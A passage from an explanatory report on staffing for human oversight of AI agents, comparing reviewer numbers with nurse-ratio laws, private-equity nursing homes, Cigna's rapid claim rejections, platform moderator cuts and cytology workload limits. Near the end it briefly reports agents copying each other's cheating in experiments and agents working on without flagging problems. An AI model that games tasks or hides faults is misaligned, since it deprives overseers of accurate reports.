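The saving from a cut is also much easier to see than the harm. Suppose the company has no filter and lets one of its ten reviewers go. It saves $100,000 over 250 working days, and the serious errors that get through rise from 35.2 a day to 35.7. If one in ten of those is ever discovered, the company will hear about 3.52 errors a day before the cut and 3.57 afterwards. Even if nothing else changed, it would need almost a century of records from before the cut, and as many again from after it, to have a good chance of detecting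 the difference. Meanwhile, reviewers will report 4.3 errors a day instead of 4.8, which could make the agents look slightly better.

Spare capacity looks like waste during quiet periods. When the company's agents ask for help 400 times an hour, 29 reviewers are idle almost a third of the time. With 22 reviewers, the average wait would be only 50 seconds longer, and on most days nobody would complain. But if requests doubled for an hour, 22 reviewers would need nine hours to clear the backlog, compared with about an hour and a quarter for 29. After a year without a surge, a manager could easily conclude that the extra seven reviewers were never necessary.

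### Four ways to reduce oversight

A company can end up with less oversight if it employs fewer reviewers, gives each one more work, uses less skilled substitutes, or allows nominal review, in which someone signs off work without examining it. The table shows each of these at the invented company, where ten reviewers initially read a random 15% of the changes made by 200 agents.

| What changes | Example | Oversight ratio | Overall catch rate |
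|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ten reviewers, 200 agents | 20 to 1 | 12% |
| Fewer people | Two reviewers leave | 25 to 1 | 9.6% |
| More work per person | The company adds 50 agents | 25 to 1 | 9.6% |
| Less skilled substitutes | New reviewers catch 40% of errors, not 80% | 20 to 1 | 6% |
| Nominal review | Reviewers approve everything in batches | 20 to 1 | Close to 0% |

The oversight ratio doesn't measure whether reviewers are less skilled or whether their review is only nominal. Nominal review would even make the company's records look better, because they would show that a person had approved every change.

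Managers can increase each person's workload without adding agents, by raising a quota or, in a slaughterhouse, speeding up the line. AI can also increase the amount of code each person has to review, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

### Nursing homes after private-equity purchases

Private-equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to make a profit within a few years. When they buy a nursing home, the owner's incentives change while the building and the local market stay much the same. These purchases are therefore a useful test of how pressure for profit affects staffing, although nurses provide care and also watch for problems.

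*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit US nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private-equity firms bought 1,674 of them. After a purchase, the hours worked by nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses, who provide most of the daily care, fell by about five minutes per patient per day, or 2.8%. Hours worked by registered nurses, who have more training, rose by 10%. Because registered nurses work a small share of nursing hours, the total still fell by 1.2%.

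The researchers also looked at deaths among Medicare patients on short stays. The purchased homes began to admit healthier patients, which could hide any harm. To adjust for this, the researchers used how close patients lived to a private-equity home, because distance affects which home people choose but has little to do with their health. With this adjustment, going to a private-equity home raised a patient's risk of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by 11%, or about two percentage points. Without it, the increase was only 2%.

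The loss of nursing hours probably explains only a small part of those deaths. Using an earlier estimate of how staffing affects mortality, Gupta and colleagues calculate that the loss would raise mortality by 0.25 percentage points, about an eighth of the total increase. They also can't fully rule out that the homes firms chose differed in ways that affected the results. But the accounts show that after a purchase, interest payments more than tripled and lease payments rose by about 77%, while the cost of nurses fell by 2% to 2.5%.

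The rise in registered nurses may reflect what regulators count, since a home must have a registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day to qualify for Medicare payments. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2026) found further evidence of this in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*. In December 2008 the US government began to publish star ratings for nursing homes. Registered nurses' hours counted towards both staffing measures, but licensed practical nurses' hours counted no more than those of nursing assistants, who cost less. Compared with similar homes, private-equity homes then increased registered nurses' hours by 17% and cut licensed practical nurses' hours by 5%. They also spent more on staff overall. Publishing a measure can therefore improve staffing, but owners may cut whatever the measure leaves out.

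Private-equity owners increased spending on nurses by $2.08 per patient per day in homes that faced strong competition, but in homes that faced weak competition they paid for the extra registered nurses by spending less on other nurses. Customers of a company that runs agents usually can't see how carefully people check the agents' work, so the company may have as little to gain from better checking as a nursing home with few competitors.

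Other studies disagree about how much harm private-equity purchases do. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that also used distance and found little evidence of worse care, though it covered long-stay residents and didn't examine deaths. Another study, in Florida, found lower staffing and higher profits after five purchases. A third, of the largest national chains, found more staffing deficiencies in private-equity homes but no change after purchase, which suggests the firms had bought homes with existing problems. A Weill Cornell study found that residents of private-equity homes were 11.1% more likely to have an emergency visit, according to Healthcare Brew's *As private equity firms buy up nursing homes* (2025).

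*Evaluating trends in private equity ownership and impacts on health outcomes*, a review of research on all kinds of health care, found no consistent benefit from private-equity ownership. Of the 27 studies that assessed quality, 12 found harm, nine found mixed effects, three found benefits and three found no clear effect, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Pressure for profit can reduce staffing, but the nursing-home evidence doesn't show that it always does.

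### Rapid reviews at a health insurer

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled some of these reviews with a system called PxDx. The system compared the test or treatment in each claim with a list of diagnoses that Cigna considered good reasons for it. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, a company doctor signed the rejection, usually in a batch with others. Over two months in 2022, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

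Careful review would have cost Cigna too much for such small claims. According to former executives, processing a rejection could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. If reviewing each rejection had cost even $200, Cigna would have spent more on the reviews than it saved by rejecting the claims. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx rejection, so it would rarely have learned of a mistake.

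Cigna says the reports mischaracterise a simple system for paying doctors faster. According to the company, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and applies only after patients have received care. Cigna also says that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to reject claims.

Neither the 94% nor the 1.2 seconds shows how many rejections were wrong. If the list of diagnoses is sound and the claim is coded correctly, a doctor may add little by checking the match again. But a doctor who doesn't open the file can't catch a mistake in the list or the coding, so the signature adds no protection.

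Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge wrote that the plan didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, by the patients' account, doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim and couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

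The judge had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna did what they allege. He found that the claims of three of the six patients had never gone through PxDx, and dismissed the parts of those patients' case that depended on PxDx. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits, but allowed them to try again. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses. Their joint stipulation proposed a timetable in which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

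Cigna's doctors also reviewed more complicated requests individually. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe a monthly spreadsheet that let more than 70 doctors compare how many cases each had handled. It listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. The reporters worked out a formula that reproduced 87% of the doctors' scores:

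score = cases handled × minutes allowed per case / minutes worked.

In 2020 Cigna told one doctor, Debby Day, to raise her productivity score to at least 70% or risk losing her job. A doctor who spent every working minute on cases allotted four minutes, but took eight minutes over each, would score 50%. Reaching 70% would mean averaging no more than 5.7 minutes each, so the target in effect limited how long Day could spend on a review. She asked how Cigna measured the quality of decisions and how often it reversed them on appeal, but says nobody would tell her.

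Day also said that Cigna had moved much of the nurses' work on these cases to the Philippines, and that the files she received contained more mistakes. One file named a mother as the patient instead of her newborn. Doctors need more time to check files with more errors, so it is risky to cut the cost of preparing files while also speeding up review. But these are one doctor's examples, and Rucker and Armstrong don't compare error rates between groups of nurses.

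Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee". It said that its doctors took four minutes on average, that it used the spreadsheet mainly to decide how many doctors it needed, and that it didn't allow doctors to approve nurses' recommendations without an independent review.

### Moderators on TikTok and X

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to report how many people moderate their content. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%. In that half-year its EU users rose by 9 million to 189 million. Social Media Today also reports that X had 2,294 moderators for the EU in November 2023 and 1,059 in the second half of 2025, a fall of 54%. X's EU users also fell by about 15% in the second half of 2025, so it may have had less content to moderate.

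A partial cut in staff can completely remove one kind of oversight. The European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024) noted that X had cut its moderators by almost 20% since its previous report. Euronews (2024) reported that X had removed all its moderators for Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish. An X representative said that the company had hired more people in another safety team and that automated tools were more effective than human staff.

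In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed around 104 million uploads from its EU platform, 94.1% of them without human review. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok said in another report that 97.6% of its automated decisions had later proved accurate. That figure covers only content the system acted on, so it reflects false alarms but not harmful posts that stayed up.

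Appeals are also a poor measure of how much harmful content platforms miss, because users mostly appeal when a platform restricts their own posts or accounts. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed. The disclosures show that TikTok and X employ far fewer moderators than they used to, but not whether the platforms now miss more harmful content.

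### When a cut makes sense

Sometimes a company needs fewer reviewers because its agents have improved. If only 0.25% of the invented company's changes contained a serious error, a reviewer would catch 0.12 errors a day, and the post would pay for itself only if each error did more than $3,333 of harm. That is the same threshold as before, when the error rate was 1% and the company bore only a quarter of the harm. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of reviewers alone whether a company cut staff because its agents are better or because its customers pay for the mistakes.

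The MASAI researchers collected evidence about missed errors by counting the cancers that screening had missed. Anthropic collected it by testing both people and its automatic check on the same dangerous commands.

Money spent on reviewers could also make people safer in other ways. At the invented company, ten reviewers without a filter let 35.2 errors through each day, and an eleventh would reduce that by 0.48. Spending that reviewer's $400 a day on better tests or clearer instructions for agents would do more good if it prevented more than 1.4% of all errors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed PxDx, made a similar argument about health insurance. He told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection manually would require many more doctors and add to the cost of medicine.

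A company that plans to cut reviewers because its agents have improved should measure the improvement before making the cuts, because the measurement requires reviewers. Over 20 working days, ten reviewers reading random changes would find about 96 errors. If the agents started making half as many errors, the reviewers would find about 48, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. A single reviewer would go from finding about ten errors to about five, which could easily be due to chance. Either way, the company also needs to plant known errors to check that its reviewers haven't become less attentive.

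### Warning signs

Suppose a company requires people to review a random 15% of changes. It starts the year with 200 agents and ten reviewers, then adds 40 agents each quarter. Two reviewers leave during a hiring freeze, and in the last quarter the finance team cuts one of the empty posts.

| Quarter | Agents | Reviewer posts | Reviewers on duty | Agents per reviewer on duty | Reviews per hour | Minutes per review |
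|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 240 | 10 | 9 | 27 | 13 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 280 | 10 | 8 | 35 | 18 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 320 | 9 | 8 | 40 | 20 | 3.0 |

The company meets its 15% target every quarter without dismissing anyone. By the end of the year, each reviewer oversees twice as many agents and spends half as long on each change. Dividing the number of agents by the number of posts gives a ratio of 36 to 1, but the real ratio is 40 to 1.

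The time per review is the most direct warning sign. It should include only time spent examining the work. The company should look at the shortest reviews as well as the average, because nobody can review a change properly in less time than it takes to read it once. Above that minimum, shorter reviews aren't always worse, so the company should also check what share of seeded errors reviewers catch.

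Approvals per hour are easier to count and can reveal when review is only nominal. One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, or more than 350 for every hour of an eight-hour working day. Even someone with no medical knowledge could see that the doctor couldn't have opened each file. A company should compare each reviewer's rate with how long a careful review takes, because comparing reviewers with one another won't help if everyone is rushing.

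A company can lose reviewers without deciding to cut them, and unfilled shifts show these losses. If one in five reviewers leaves each year, a year-long hiring freeze turns a team of ten into a team of eight. The company should record the hours people spend reviewing, since a reviewer in a meeting isn't reviewing. It should also count absences separately for each kind of work, because an overall figure can hide the loss of a whole group. X's overall cut was almost 20%, but four languages lost all their moderators.

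The earliest sign is a company adding agents without adding reviewers, which it can notice before anyone has to rush. Every 20 extra agents make another 400 changes a day. To keep reviewing 15% of changes at the same speed, the company needs one more reviewer at $400 a day. A proposal that leaves out this cost should state how much less of the work people will check, or how much less time they will spend on each change.

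## Whether minimum nurse staffing rules have worked

Hospitals and nursing homes, like the invented company, are tempted to run with too few people. Some governments have responded with a minimum-ratio rule, which sets the fewest staff a provider may have for a given number of patients. To judge such a rule, you need to know whether staffing rose, whether patients did better, and what else changed as providers complied.

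Registered nurses' hours per patient day on general wards across the United States rose by 22.9% between 2004 and 2011, according to *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*, and most of the hospitals measured were in states without a required nurse-to-patient ratio. In a simple before-and-after comparison, a law that took effect in 2004 would therefore have appeared to work even if it had done nothing. The better studies compare the change at hospitals the rule affected with the change at hospitals it didn't, a method called difference-in-differences.

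### California

California passed its law in 1999, but the ratios took effect only in January 2004. General medical and surgical wards had to have at least one nurse for every six patients, and from 2005 one for every five. The minimum applies at all times.

The rule increased nurse staffing. Raja (2023), in *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*, compared hospitals that had averaged fewer than one nurse for every four patients with those that had averaged more. She chose this cutoff because a hospital whose annual average meets the minimum can still fall below it on some shifts. At hospitals below the cutoff, the rule added 58 minutes of nursing time per patient per day, or 21%, after adjusting for how sick the patients were. Without that adjustment, the increase was 36 minutes.

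By 2006 only seven of the 212 hospitals in the study were below the minimum on average, although the state had no set fines for breaking the rule until 2020. Raja found little change in intensive care units, where the limit had been two patients per nurse since the 1970s. This makes it less likely that something else at these hospitals caused the increase on general wards.

It is harder to say whether patients did better. *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) gives the most favourable estimate, drawing on a 2006 survey of 22,336 hospital nurses. Nurses on medical and surgical wards had 4.8 patients each in California, 6.8 in New Jersey and 6.5 in Pennsylvania. In all three states, surgical patients were more likely to die in hospitals where nurses had more patients. The paper calculates that with California's workloads,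 New Jersey would have had 13.9% fewer surgical deaths and Pennsylvania 10.6% fewer.

That calculation doesn't test the law. It assumes that a badly staffed hospital would do as well as a well-staffed one if it hired more nurses, although the two may differ in other ways. The study also had no data from before 2004, and Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that it can't establish cause and effect.

Studies that followed hospitals over time found less evidence that the rules helped patients. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* found that nurses' workloads fell at hospitals that had been short of nurses, but patients' outcomes didn't improve any more there than elsewhere. *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* compared California with 12 other states between 2000 and 2006. Deaths after complications fell by more at some California hospitals than in the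 other states, but infections caused by medical care also rose by more at some California hospitals. Rates of respiratory failure and of sepsis after surgery didn't change significantly. The extra nurses may have noticed infections that would otherwise have been missed, or the mixed results may be partly chance, because the researchers tested several outcomes in four groups of hospitals.

Raja studied heart attack patients using data up to 2008. Their stays became 5% shorter, or about a quarter of a day, and they were no more likely to return within 30 days, so hospitals probably weren't sending them home too early. The reduction in stays grew from 2.6% within a year of the rule to 6.9% after three years, which may be why it didn't show up in studies that stopped in 2006.

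She found no fall in deaths in hospital. One explanation is that patients close to death are usually in intensive care, where the rule changed nothing. The expected effect is also small enough that a study could easily miss it. Her figures imply that the affected hospitals went from about 5.2 patients per nurse to 4.3. If each extra patient raises the odds of death by 7%, as in the 2002 Pennsylvania study, that change would lower the odds by about 6%.

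### Who did the extra nursing in California

Critics of the law feared that hospitals would comply by hiring licensed vocational nurses, who may have only a year of training. Registered nurses on general wards earned 63% more per hour than vocational nurses, who could provide up to half of the required hours under the law.

The two main studies appear to disagree about how much hospitals relied on vocational nurses. Raja found that about a third of the additional nursing time came from them. In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, only 15% of California nurses said that their hospital had increased its use of vocational nurses, and 25% said it had reduced it. But about half of the nurses surveyed said their hospital's ratios hadn't changed since the law, so many of them worked at hospitals that hadn't needed to hire anyone. Raja's figures are better evidence on this point because they come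 from the hours that hospitals reported and cover the hospitals that did have to hire.

The dilution was modest, though. Vocational nurses provided 13% of nursing hours at the median hospital in 2000. If the affected hospitals started at the same share, vocational nurses' share there rose to roughly 17%, while each patient also got about 39 more minutes a day from registered nurses.

Hospitals also appear to have cut some other staff. A third of nurses reported less use of unlicensed care workers, and 27% reported less support from people such as housekeepers and clerks. Raja estimates that nurse time rose by 58 minutes per patient day and total staff time, excluding doctors, rose by 52, so these cuts offset only about a tenth of the increase. She also cites evidence from the economist Munnich that hospitals reclassified some nurse managers as bedside nurses, so the recorded ratios at those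 hospitals may have improved more than care did.

### Queensland

Queensland's rule began on 1 July 2016 in 27 public hospitals. Their medical and surgical wards must average at least one nurse for every four patients on morning and afternoon shifts, and one for every seven at night. California's limit is five patients per nurse on every shift, which is looser than Queensland's during the day but stricter at night. A ward with 28 patients and three shifts a day needs 18 nurse shifts a day under either rule, split seven, seven and four in Queensland and six, six and six in California.

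McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, compared the 27 hospitals with 28 others in the state that treated similar patients. They used records of about 232,000 patients from the year before the rule and 257,000 from 2018. The state didn't choose the hospitals at random, so the covered ones may have had sicker patients or better equipment from the start. To account for this, the researchers compared each group in 2018 with the same group before the rule.

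| Outcome | 27 hospitals with ratios | 28 comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death within 30 days | Down 11% (5% to 16% down) | Up 7% (3% down to 17% up) |
| Odds of readmission within 7 days | No change (5% down to 4% up) | Up 6% (1% to 12% up) |

Patients' stays became shorter in both groups, but by 5% more in the hospitals with ratios.

The odds of death fell by 11% at the covered hospitals and rose by 7% at the comparison hospitals, a relative fall of about 17% (0.89 / 1.07 = 0.83). Only the 11% fall was statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that the two groups changed differently. A rough calculation from the published ranges puts plausible values for the relative fall between 7% and 26%, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. However, more than a third of it comes from the rise in deaths at the comparison hospitals. If those hospitals got worse for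 an unrelated reason, such as trouble recruiting doctors, the 17% figure overstates the rule's effect.

After the rule, the number of hospitals with more than 4.5 patients per nurse fell from 30 to 21 among the 36 with reliable figures, and most of the improvement was at hospitals the rule covered. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, 7% lower odds of readmission and 3% shorter stays. At that rate, nurses at the covered hospitals would need to have had about 1.6 fewer patients each to account for the whole 11% fall in the odds of death. But the 7% estimate for deaths could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%, so the data can't show how much of the fall came from staffing.

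*RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021), the research team's slides, estimates that the covered hospitals avoided 145 deaths, or about one for every 1,100 patients, as well as 255 readmissions and 29,222 days in hospital. It also estimates that the shorter stays and avoided readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

The study has data from only two points in time, so it can't show whether deaths were already falling faster at the covered hospitals before 2016. Raja could check for earlier trends over many years. The staffing figures come from surveys that 32% of nurses answered before the rule and 27% afterwards. The deaths and readmissions come from official records, though, so low response rates can't have produced the difference in those outcomes between the two groups. Queensland Health, which introduced the ratios, helped pay for the research,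 although the researchers say they are solely responsible for the findings.

The Queensland study followed the same hospitals over time, which removes the effect of any constant advantage, so it is less vulnerable to unmeasured differences between hospitals than the three-state survey. It is the best evidence that a minimum ratio can save lives, but it is one study of one state.

### Rules that change little

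In 2014 Massachusetts limited intensive care nurses to one or two patients each, depending on how sick the patients were. In a 2018 paper, Anica Law and colleagues compared teaching hospitals in the state with hospitals elsewhere. Nurses in Massachusetts went from about 1.4 patients each to about 1.3, but this drop was no larger than in other states. Deaths and complications didn't fall by more than elsewhere either.

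The average nurse was already well within the limit, so the law could affect only the busiest shifts, and the result is weak evidence against ratios in general. It shows what to expect from a minimum close to most hospitals' existing staffing. Such a minimum may still be worth having if it stops staffing from falling later. The study can't show what happened at smaller community hospitals, where staffing may have been worse.

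A demanding rule can also fail if nobody enforces it. South Korean law requires two nurses for every five patients, but in 2013 only 63% of the larger hospitals complied, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*. The paper calls the requirement low by international standards. It sounds much stricter than California's, presumably because it counts all the nurses a hospital employs, not just those on duty.

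South Korea also pays hospitals according to staffing grades, and it changed the basis for those grades from nurses per bed to nurses per patient. *Improvement in nurse staffing ratios according to policy changes* points out that a hospital with many empty beds could get a better grade under the new formula without adding any nurses. Grades kept improving after the change, so some hospitals may have hired more nurses, but the study couldn't separate the effect of hiring from that of the new formula.

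### Nursing homes

By 2021, 39 US states had their own staffing minimums for nursing homes. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) examines what happened when California raised its minimum in 2018 from 3.2 to 3.5 hours of care per resident per day and added a separate minimum of 2.4 hours from nursing assistants. Compared with homes in neighbouring states, California homes increased total staffing by 4.8%, or about 11 minutes per resident per day. In 2019, about 90% of homes met the new total minimum, but only 70% met the minimum for assistants.

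Only three of 13 quality measures showed statistically significant improvement, even at the loose 10% level. Chance alone would produce about one such result among 13. The homes may have improved slightly, but an extra 11 minutes a day probably wasn't enough to change much.

Min Chen and David Grabowski reported in 2015 that older minimums in California and Ohio had raised nursing hours by about 5%, but that homes had relied more on less qualified carers and cut support staff. They still found fewer serious breaches of care standards. Private-equity owners responded to the federal star ratings by adding registered nurses instead, because the ratings counted those nurses twice. In both cases, homes hired the staff that let them meet the standard most cheaply.

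The US government tried to set a national minimum for nursing homes in 2024. The rule would have required 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including 0.55 hours from a registered nurse and 2.45 from an aide. It would also have required a registered nurse on site around the clock. Homes in towns and cities would have had to meet the first requirements by May 2026, and rural homes would have had until May 2029 to meet the last.

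None of these requirements took effect. Republican-led states and industry groups sued, calling the rule an existential threat to nursing homes, as Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025) reports. A federal court in Texas ruled that the health department had exceeded its legal powers, and in June 2025 a court in Iowa also struck down the minimums. In July Congress barred the government from enforcing them until the end of September 2034. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, then withdrew them in its *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025). Since February 2, 2026, homes have again needed a registered nurse for only eight hours a day, under the older federal requirement.

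CMS estimates that the repeal will save $55.1 billion over ten years.

| Requirement | Estimated saving from repeal over ten years |
|---|---|
| Separate minimums for registered nurses and aides | $33.0 billion |
| Minimum of 3.48 hours in total | $17.5 billion |
| Registered nurse on site at all times | $4.3 billion |
| Paperwork | $0.3 billion |

Most of the cost would have come from specifying which staff had to provide the care. A rule that set only a total staffing level would have been much cheaper, but homes could have met it almost entirely with their least expensive staff.

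But the agency also estimates that the repeal will cost Medicare $3.3 billion, because better staffing would have kept some residents out of hospital. It didn't estimate this effect for other insurers. Neither total includes the value of residents' health, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether the rule was worth having.

### Cost, shortages and flexibility

Hospitals say that ratios cost too much. Raja found that wages per patient day rose by 9% on general wards at the California hospitals that had to add nurses. Healthcare Economist's *Mandatory nurse staffing ratios and hospital quality* (2009) quotes a California HealthCare Foundation paper that couldn't tie the ratios to any change in hospitals' finances. Both results can be true because nurses' pay was only 28% of general wards' total costs, and those wards are one part of a hospital.

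Hospitals below the threshold also limited the cost by closing an average of 16 of their 118 general beds. Only about 56% of the beds had been in use beforehand, so Raja interprets the closures as a reduction in spare capacity. Patients probably didn't notice on ordinary days, but a hospital with fewer staffed beds has less room in an epidemic.

Whether better staffing pays for itself depends on who receives the savings. Queensland's government runs the public hospitals, so it saves money when patients go home sooner. A private hospital that earns money from readmissions could lose income by preventing them. A company that bears only a quarter of the harm from its AI agents' errors has the same problem.

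The second objection is that there aren't enough nurses to hire. California is evidence against this, at least where providers have time to prepare. In 2000 its hospitals averaged a 20% vacancy rate for registered nurses. Between 2000 and 2007 the state gained 26 nursing programmes, enrolment rose by about 25%, and more nurses arrived from other states. Hospitals had more than four years between the law and the first ratios, and 38 rural hospitals got waivers. Average pay for registered nurses fell by 3.3% at the affected hospitals compared with the others, which Raja suggests is because the new nurses tended to be younger and less experienced.

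Nursing homes may find it harder to recruit, as their incomplete compliance in California suggests. When CMS repealed the federal minimum, it said the rule could force rural and tribal homes to close, although the rule included exemptions. Nobody can test that prediction now. Some of the agency's evidence of a shortage is also careless. For example, it cites a projection that the United States will have only 63,720 full-time registered nurses in 2030, when it already has millions.

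The third objection is that a fixed number doesn't vary with how much care patients need. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS scraps 24-hour RN rule for nursing facilities* quotes a critic who objects to "arbitrary, one-size-fits-all numbers set by regulation". The objection has some merit. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* (Park and Newbold, 2026) cites a survey of 122 British hospitals in which 82% of wards met the recommended ratio by day, although the hospitals together had 12% fewer nursing hours than their patients needed. But this shows that a minimum can be too low for some wards, which is a reason to add nurses above it, as the rule allows. The rule only stops hospitals from going below the minimum, which is a real loss only on wards whose patients need unusually little care.

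### Ratios compared with required staffing methods

Some governments let hospitals decide how many nurses a ward needs, but require a method for deciding. Under a 2016 Welsh law, health boards must calculate staffing for each adult medical and surgical ward from the patients' needs, the judgement of senior nurses, and records of harm such as falls and medication errors. They must then take all reasonable steps to provide that many nurses. Scotland's 2019 law, which came into force in 2024, sets out a common method for calculating staffing. It also requires health boards to assess risks from short staffing as they arise and to have a way for staff to report them to managers. England has national guidelines, but no direct penalties for hospitals that ignore them, according to *A Delphi-based framework for optimizing nurse staffing in Chinese hospitals*. Twelve US states require hospitals to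 have staffing committees or to disclose their staffing levels.

A method for calculating how many nurses are needed is better in principle than a minimum ratio, because it can put more nurses where patients are sicker. But *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools*, a review of these methods, finds no agreement on how to calculate the right number. It points out that hospitals under a minimum ratio face the same problem, since some patients will always need more than the minimum provides.

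No study appears to have directly compared a fixed ratio with a required method, but two of the cases above allow a rough comparison. California required a method before it set ratios. From 1996, hospitals had to give the state a staffing plan based on how sick their patients were. Raja cites evidence that these plans didn't really constrain hospitals, partly because each hospital wrote its own. The ratios did lead hospitals to add nurses.

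Queensland Health's *Nurse-to-patient ratios* describes a planning framework that health services must use alongside the legal minimum ratios and nurses' judgement. The comparison hospitals were also public hospitals in the state, so they were presumably using the same framework. If so, the fall in deaths is the effect of adding a ratio to the framework, which suggests that the framework alone wasn't enough.

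Part of the explanation may be that anyone can check a ratio. A California nurse with six patients on a general ward knows that the hospital is breaking the law, and nurses' unions encouraged their members to report violations. A nurse at a hospital that uses a method to calculate staffing would have to know the calculated staffing requirement for that day and whether managers had entered honest figures. This makes a ratio easier to enforce, but also easier to meet on paper by changing who counts as a nurse.

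The US government sets no meaningful minimum for nursing home staffing. Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* explains that the repeal kept the part of the 2024 rule that tells homes how to assess the resources their residents need. California's experience in the 1990s gives little reason to expect these assessments alone to raise staffing.

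### What carries over to agents

The size of the benefit doesn't carry over to overseeing AI agents, because a reviewer mostly checks work, while nurses also treat patients. Some of the lives saved in Queensland may be due to care that patients would otherwise have missed.

How hospitals responded is more relevant, because companies would probably respond to a similar rule in the same ways, such as by hiring cheaper reviewers or reclassifying managers. Companies could also comply on paper much faster. Hospitals mostly had to add nursing hours to meet the ratios, but a company can halve the number of agents per person by merging every two agents into one, leaving the same amount of work to check.

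Park and Newbold point out that a ratio also limits the damage one person can do. With one nurse to four patients, a tired nurse's mistake reaches four people, and a colleague may notice it. They argue that this protection depends on people making mistakes independently, and that an AI system working without review at each step could make the same mistake with every patient. They present this as a hypothesis and have no cases from nursing yet. Agents give more reason for concern, because in Vaid's experiments they copied each other's cheating. At the invented company, if all 200 agents ran on the same model, a ratio of 20 to 1 wouldn't confine a fault to 20 of them.

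Factories have put one worker in charge of many machines. Park and Newbold attribute Toyota's ability to do this to a principle that a machine must stop itself and alert someone when something goes wrong. Similarly, a nurse can rely on some patients to press a call button. AI agents often keep working without alerting anyone to a problem, so a ratio that is safe for those machines could be far too high for agents.

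## Workload limits in laboratories, slaughterhouses, operating rooms and robotaxis

Some workload limits, unlike nurse staffing rules, apply to people whose main job is to inspect or supervise. In the United States, nobody may read more than 100 cervical smears a day, slaughter lines have maximum speeds, and Medicare pays its rate for directing anaesthesia only when a doctor directs it for no more than four operations at once. A Chinese guideline allows each remote operator to oversee up to three robotaxis. The smear limit is the closest precedent for AI agents, because laboratories have had to adapt it to machines that examine the slides first.

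### The 100-slide limit for cervical smears

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to recognise abnormal cells, examines the sample on a slide under a microscope. Most slides are normal, and an abnormal one may have only a few suspicious cells among tens of thousands. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis* reports that smears detect only 50% to 70% of serious precancerous changes. In some of the missed cases, the abnormal cells never reached the slide, so the cytotechnologist could not have found them.

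In 1987 Walt Bogdanich reported in the Wall Street Journal that some US laboratories were missing cancers because overworked technicians rushed through smears, often for a fixed payment per slide. Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the next year. Since 1992, regulations under that law have limited each person to 100 slides in 24 hours across all laboratories, and those 100 slides must take at least eight hours. That is at most 12.5 slides an hour, as *Informatics applied to cytology* notes, or 4.8 minutes per slide.

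Under the regulations, this maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) states that a supervisor must set a personal limit for each reader, based on performance, and reassess it every six months. Laboratories measure performance partly by rereading at least 10% of the cases that a reader called normal.

That sample is small for judging one person. A reader who passes 60 slides a day as normal would have about 750 reread in six months. If one in 100 of those were abnormal, the second reader would find seven or eight at most. A very careless reader would probably stand out, but an average one would be hard to tell from a good one.

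The limit's own effect on missed cancers is hard to measure because the same law introduced rereading and regular tests of readers' skill. There is more reason to doubt that 100 slides is a low enough limit. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, told a federal advisory committee that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, though changing the number alone wouldn't be enough. New York State's formula, as it appears in revisions proposed by the Wadsworth Center (2026), is based on 80 slides in eight hours, or 6 minutes each.

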